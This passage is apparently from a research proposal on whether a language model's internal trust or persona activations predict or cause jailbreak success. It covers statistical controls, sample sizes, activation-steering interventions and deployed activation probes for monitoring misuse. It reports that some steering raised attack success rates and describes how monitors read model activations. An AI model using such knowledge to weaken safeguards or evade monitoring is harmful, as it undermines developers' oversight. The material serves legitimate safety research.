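Suppose the regression without *S* predicts a 50% chance of success for every attempt, while the one with *S* predicts 60% for half of the attempts and 40% for the other half. *G* is about +0.020 if the predictions with *S* are correct, and about −0.020 if every attempt has a 50% chance, because *S* then adds no information and makes the predictions worse.

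Fit to the training data is a weaker test because adding a predictor can never make the fit worse. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds predictors to a mixed-effects logistic regression one at a time and checks whether each improves the fit by more than chance would. This helps exclude useless predictors but cannot show whether a trust score will work on a new attack family. The regression has no estimate of $v_a$ for a new family, so its predictions are based on average attack strength. Researchers should therefore also report the AUROC within each new family, which does not depend on the family's overall success rate.

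A raw correlation can be large even when trust adds nothing. Suppose the success rate of attempts has a correlation of −0.8 with the refusal signal, and trust has a correlation of −0.7 with that signal and no other link to success. Trust and success then have a correlation of 0.56. The partial correlation, which takes the refusal signal into account, is

$$\frac{r_{Sy}-r_{Ry}\,r_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Ry}^2)(1-r_{SR}^2)}}=\frac{0.56-0.56}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.49)}}=0$$

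where *y* is the success rate. Someone who already knew the refusal signal would learn nothing more from the trust score.

However, this result depends on measuring refusal accurately. If the measured refusal projection correlates at only 0.8 with the true signal, the partial correlation rises to 0.32. Trust then seems to add information only because it is a second noisy measure of refusal. To reduce this problem, researchers should include several refusal directions, or a probe trained to predict refusal, instead of one projection.

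Researchers should also test *S* without *R* and *H*, because a score that affects jailbreaking only through refusal could still give an earlier warning.

### How many attempts are enough

Attempts that share a request are not independent, because models answer some requests more readily than others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this dependence as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between requests. If researchers try each of *n* requests in *k* ways, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision is

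$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For 100 requests tried 50 ways with ρ = 0.3, this gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{5000}{1+49\times 0.3}=\frac{5000}{15.7}\approx 318$$

At an attack success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 5,000 independent trials. Trying each request 100 ways would raise the effective number of independent trials only to 326, while 200 requests would double it to 637.

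The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot study. If it were 0.45, the 5,000 attempts would provide as much information as about 217 independent trials. The regression must also account for this correlation, as Garg and colleagues did by grouping all the answers to each prompt.

These figures apply to the overall ASR and to predictors that have the same value for every attempt on a request. A trust score that varies between attempts on the same request can be tested more precisely, because comparing those attempts cancels out the request's difficulty. But if the attack's wording largely determines the trust score, and the outcomes of attempts that share an attack have a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 attempts provide only about as much information as 163 independent ones.

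The number of attack families limits how far the results generalise. With ten families, researchers could leave out each in turn and count how often the trust or persona score improves predictions for the omitted family. If the families were independent and the score were equally likely to help or hurt in each, it would help in at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time.

If the link is tested by comparing models, the sample size is the number of models. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between trust scores and attack success rate with 80% probability, at the usual 0.05 significance level, takes about 29 independent models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Several sizes of one model family would count as fewer models, because they are not independent.

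### Holding the signal at its normal value

In the intervention part of the study, researchers would run real attacks while keeping the trust or persona signal where it would be without them. If $\hat s$ is the direction and $s_0$ is the projection for the same request with no attack, they would replace each activation *x* with

$$x'=x+(s_0-\hat s\cdot x)\,\hat s$$

Researchers could test the link by undoing an attack's effect on the model's trust representation. If the attack raises the activation's projection onto the unit trust direction $\hat s$ from 2 to 5, they would subtract $3\hat s$ from the activation. They would repeat the correction at later layers, which might otherwise raise the projection again. If the attack works by raising trust, it should succeed less often after the correction.

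A fall in the attack success rate would be weak evidence without controls, because Korznikov and colleagues found that moving activations in random directions also changes how often models give harmful answers. One control would be to move the activations the same distance along random directions that match their natural variation. With 99 random directions, a trust direction with no special effect would have only a 1% chance of producing the largest fall.

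Another control would move the activation the same distance along the direction for an irrelevant persona, such as someone who prefers coffee to tea. Random directions cannot replace this control, because meaningful directions with no obvious link to harm can have large effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42% without any attack. *Steering Externalities* reports that even steering for an output format weakened safeguards.

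Researchers should count incoherent replies separately from safe ones. Korznikov and colleagues counted them as safe, and in Falcon3-7B the strongest random steering produced fewer harmful answers than moderate steering because the text stopped making sense. A correction that damages the model could likewise seem to protect it. They should also check refusals of harmless requests, which would rise if the correction simply made the model more cautious.

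### What each result would mean

Before the study, researchers should state the smallest gain they consider useful, such as an increase of 0.02 in AUROC. A result counts against the link only if the whole confidence interval for the measured gain lies below that threshold. The refusal projection can serve as a check on the method, because if it also fails to predict success on familiar attacks, the study may be unable to detect any signal.

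| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| No useful gain from *S* on familiar or new attacks, with a narrow confidence interval | The score does not predict jailbreaks in the models tested |
| A gain on familiar attacks but none on new families | The score recognises particular attacks, and there is no evidence of a general link |
| A gain without *R* and *H* but none with them | The score repeats the refusal or harm signal or acts through it, and is useful only if it is available earlier |
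| A gain on new families with accurate measures of *R* and *H* | The score holds information that the refusal and harm signals lack |
| A gain within each model but none between models | The score can flag risky prompts or contexts but cannot rank models |
| A gain between models but none within them | The score can help rank models but cannot flag individual attempts |
| A positive effect in some models and a negative one in others | Each model needs its own calibration, and no general rule holds |
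| A gain in prediction, but holding the signal normal lowers ASR no more than the controls do | The score predicts jailbreaks, but there is no evidence that it causes them |
| No gain in prediction, but holding the signal normal lowers ASR more than the controls do | The signal affects jailbreaks but does not vary in a way that helps to predict them |
| A gain on new families, and a larger fall in ASR than under the controls | The signal both predicts jailbreaks and contributes to them |
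| A confidence interval that includes both zero and a useful gain | The study was too small to decide |

A negative result would apply only to the directions and models tested, because a model might represent trust in several directions or in a form that no single projection can capture. If several independently built trust vectors all distinguished honest from deceptive users but failed to predict jailbreaks, that would be much stronger evidence against the link than the same failure from one vector.

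### Who could run the study

An academic group could run the study on open-weight models. Testing 100 requests with 50 attacks on 30 models would take 150,000 prompts and, at 20 replies each, 3 million replies. The researchers would have to record the activation at the end of each prompt only once, because all 20 replies share it. Replies are fairly cheap to produce. Helm and colleagues made about 1.5 million requests to commercial services for around $1,000 in an experiment on jailbreak defences. A study that records activations would cost more, because the researchers would have to run the models themselves.

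Closed models are harder to study because outsiders can see their replies but not their activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists this need for access as a limitation of its probes. A developer could run the study alone, but outsiders would then have to trust its choice of attacks. It would be better for the developer to register its vectors first and for outside researchers to then supply attacks it has never seen. The developer could release the scores and outcome of each attempt without revealing the model's weights. It would also have to keep a copy of the model, since some versions that Helm and colleagues tested are no longer available.

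Some developers already have much of the necessary infrastructure. Google DeepMind has deployed its cyberattack probes in Gemini. They use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier, because the model computes the activations anyway. Anthropic published a design for similar probes in the same month, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). These probes detect misuse rather than trust or persona, but computing one more projection from the same activations would take very little extra compute.

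Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) also suggested that developers could measure persona vectors during deployment to detect shifts in a model's personality, including shifts caused by jailbreaks. This kind of monitoring inspects a model's activations, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that developers need such methods more urgently as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

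Anthropic researchers can also read some of what a model represents about its user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions included user traits, such as occupation, that the model could infer from context. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and published trained versions for several open models. To use it in a jailbreak study, researchers would have to turn each description into a number, for example by having a judge model rate how trustworthy the described user seems. They would need to choose the scoring method before running any attacks.
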